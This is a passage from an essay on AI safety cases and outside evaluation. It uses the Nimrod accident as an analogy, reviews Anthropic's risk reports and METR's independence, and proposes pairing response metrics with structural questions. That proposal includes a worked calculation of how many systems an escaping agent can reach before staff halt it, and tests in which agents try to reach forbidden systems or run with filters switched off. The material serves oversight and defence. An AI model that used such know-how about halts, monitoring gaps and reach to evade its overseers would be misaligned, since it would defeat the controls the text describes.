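The best-known failure of a safety case involved an RAF Nimrod that caught fire over Afghanistan in 2006, killing all 14 people on board. Leaking fuel had probably reached a hot pipe. BAE Systems had recently produced a safety case for the aircraft, and the lawyer Charles Haddon-Cave concluded in the Nimrod Review (2009) that a careful one would have identified the danger. The people involved had assumed the Nimrod was safe because it had flown successfully for about 30 years, so the safety case became a paperwork exercise. BAE Systems had left about 40% of the hazards open. Haddon-Cave wanted to keep safety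 cases but make them shorter and have people who knew the aircraft write them. He also proposed calling them "risk cases" so that nobody would start by assuming the aircraft was safe.

AI developers have begun to write similar documents. *Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (Bowman, Wagner and colleagues, 2025) argued that the risk from misaligned behaviour by the company's models was very low, and appeared with an internal and an outside review. Anthropic organised the equivalent part of its August 2026 report around eight numbered claims, one of which is that its analysis of possible threats is sufficient. Numbering the claims lets reviewers reject one without rejecting the whole report.

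Reviewers have repeatedly agreed with Anthropic's conclusions while doubting its arguments. METR accepted the conclusion about automated research in the company's February report but found the evidence inadequate. Jurkovic and colleagues came to a similar view of the section on misalignment in August. Then, in its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the risk from July's models was low but thought the models might already have crossed the company's early-warning threshold.

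This pattern resembles the early stages of the Nimrod problem. While everyone believes that models are too weak to cause a catastrophe, little depends on the quality of the safety argument, and its writers get little practice at making one that has to be right. An AI safety case is more likely to favour structural work if someone has the authority to stop a training run when the case fails. It should also contain claims that a test could refute, such as "no agent in this environment can reach the internet", rather than claims that are hard to refute, such as "our monitoring is effective".

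### Giving outside evaluators access

Boards and legislators rely on simple figures partly because they can't judge the engineering. Evaluators with enough expertise and access could report on structural work that can't be summed up in a figure. Outside reviews have already helped expose a missed break-in at Anthropic and gaps in OpenAI's monitoring.

Anthropic said on 15 October 2026 that it had begun giving a METR team access similar to an employee's (*An update on independent evaluators*, 2026). It believes evaluators should have expertise and independence, and should hold no equity in the company they evaluate. Six METR staff now work in Anthropic's offices. The company can't veto their findings (Boero, *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic*, 2026), but it can require them to redact some sensitive information (EconoTimes, *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access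 to Internal AI Tools*, 2026).

METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) reports that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence the evaluators found most informative, to avoid helping competitors. METR could still publish its main conclusions, disclose the redactions and describe the kinds of evidence that were missing. Readers therefore have to trust METR's judgement on much of the evidence, which is better than having to trust Anthropic's, provided METR is independent.

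Gyges (2026), in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, argues that METR is not a meaningful check. METR discloses that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies, and that it shares a research centre with some of them. It takes no cash from developers but accepts free use of their models, which Gyges values in the millions of dollars. Gyges also traces $10 million of METR's funding, through a programme at the RAND Corporation, to a charity whose main donors have invested in Anthropic, but can't show that anyone intended the money for METR. METR has only about 35 employees, and Anthropic can withdraw their access.

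METR raised commitments of about $71 million in the six months to August 2026, so no single $10 million grant is likely to control it. A small staff can also learn a lot by sampling. If six evaluators tested 60 randomly chosen barriers and found all of them in place, probably fewer than 5% of the company's barriers would be missing, however large the company was. But the evaluators would need to choose the sample themselves from a complete list.

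Companies' power to withdraw access is a more serious problem. METR says in its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), which covered four developers, that its relationships with companies influenced its process, including how hard it contested redactions, and that companies could leave without publicity. An evaluator that hopes to be invited back has a reason to avoid some disputes with the company, though this doesn't mean that METR softened its findings, several of which were unwelcome to Anthropic.

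Evidence from pollution auditing suggests that auditors report more honestly when the companies they inspect don't choose and pay them. In the Indian state of Gujarat, factories used to choose and pay the auditors who measured their pollution. *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) describes a trial that assigned auditors to some factories at random, paid them from a central fund and had others recheck their work. These auditors were about 80% less likely to report falsely that a factory met the standard, and the factories then polluted less. The size of the effect may not carry over to AI developers, because their safeguards are much harder to measure than pollution.

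Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026) says that the company and Accenture, a consulting firm, each expect to invest at least $1 billion in evaluation over five years. It acknowledges that there are no standards yet for what evaluators should see or how they should report, and no settled way to fund them. Accenture also earns money by helping businesses use AI. If all developers paid into a fund and someone else assigned the evaluators, the arrangement would be closer to what worked in Gujarat.

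### A proposal: pair each response metric with a structural question

An AI developer could combine these remedies in its quarterly safety report, though this approach is untested. Whenever the company reports a response metric to its board, it would also answer a question about what the system allows.

| Response metric | Structural question | How to check the answer |
|---|---|---|
| Time from detection to alert | What could an agent reach before the alert? | Release test agents in a copy of the environment |
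| Time from a decision to a halt | What work could continue after the halt? | Hold unannounced shutdown drills |
| Share of known activity monitored | What can reach the internet without appearing on the list? | Compare network records with the list |
| Alerts reviewed | Which causes produced the most alerts, and has anyone removed them? | Repeat the conditions that produced them |
| Dangerous actions blocked | What would stop the action if the filter were off? | Switch the filter off in a test |

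The pairing of alert time with reach shows why both are necessary. Suppose an agent's permissions and network connections allow it to enter N systems, it enters v new ones a minute, and staff stop it after T minutes. Then

reach = the smaller of N and v × T

If N is 40, v is 1 and T is 30, the agent reaches 30 systems. Halving the time cuts that to 15, which is a large improvement. But if the agent is ten times faster, it reaches all 40 systems within four minutes, so halving the time from 30 minutes to 15 achieves nothing. Restricting its permissions to three systems would limit the damage to three in both cases. (Some systems matter much more than others, so a real report would list the most sensitive ones separately.)

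The structural fix isn't always the better choice. An agent that maintains all of a company's computers needs access to all of them, and if it works slowly, a faster halt may be the best protection available. The board could use the calculation to tell which case it faces.

An outside evaluator would check a random sample of the answers, because otherwise staff could fill in the structural column with reassuring text. Any monitoring added after an incident would have an end date unless the investigators explained in writing why no barrier was feasible. Engineers would have time reserved for building the barriers.

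A company with many research teams could test the proposal at modest cost. It could randomly assign teams to use the paired report, to receive extra staff for faster response at the same cost, or to carry on as before. Test agents would then try to reach forbidden systems in each team's environment. If they succeed in 10% of attempts at first, the company would need about 430 attempts in each group for an 80% chance of detecting a fall to 5%, and more if attempts against the same team tend to succeed or fail together. The company should also record engineers' hours to see whether the paired report moved work toward structural fixes.

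If the hours shifted but the test agents still got just as far, the paired report would have changed spending without reducing risk. The company would have no reason to prefer structural work at that price if the teams with extra response staff did equally well.
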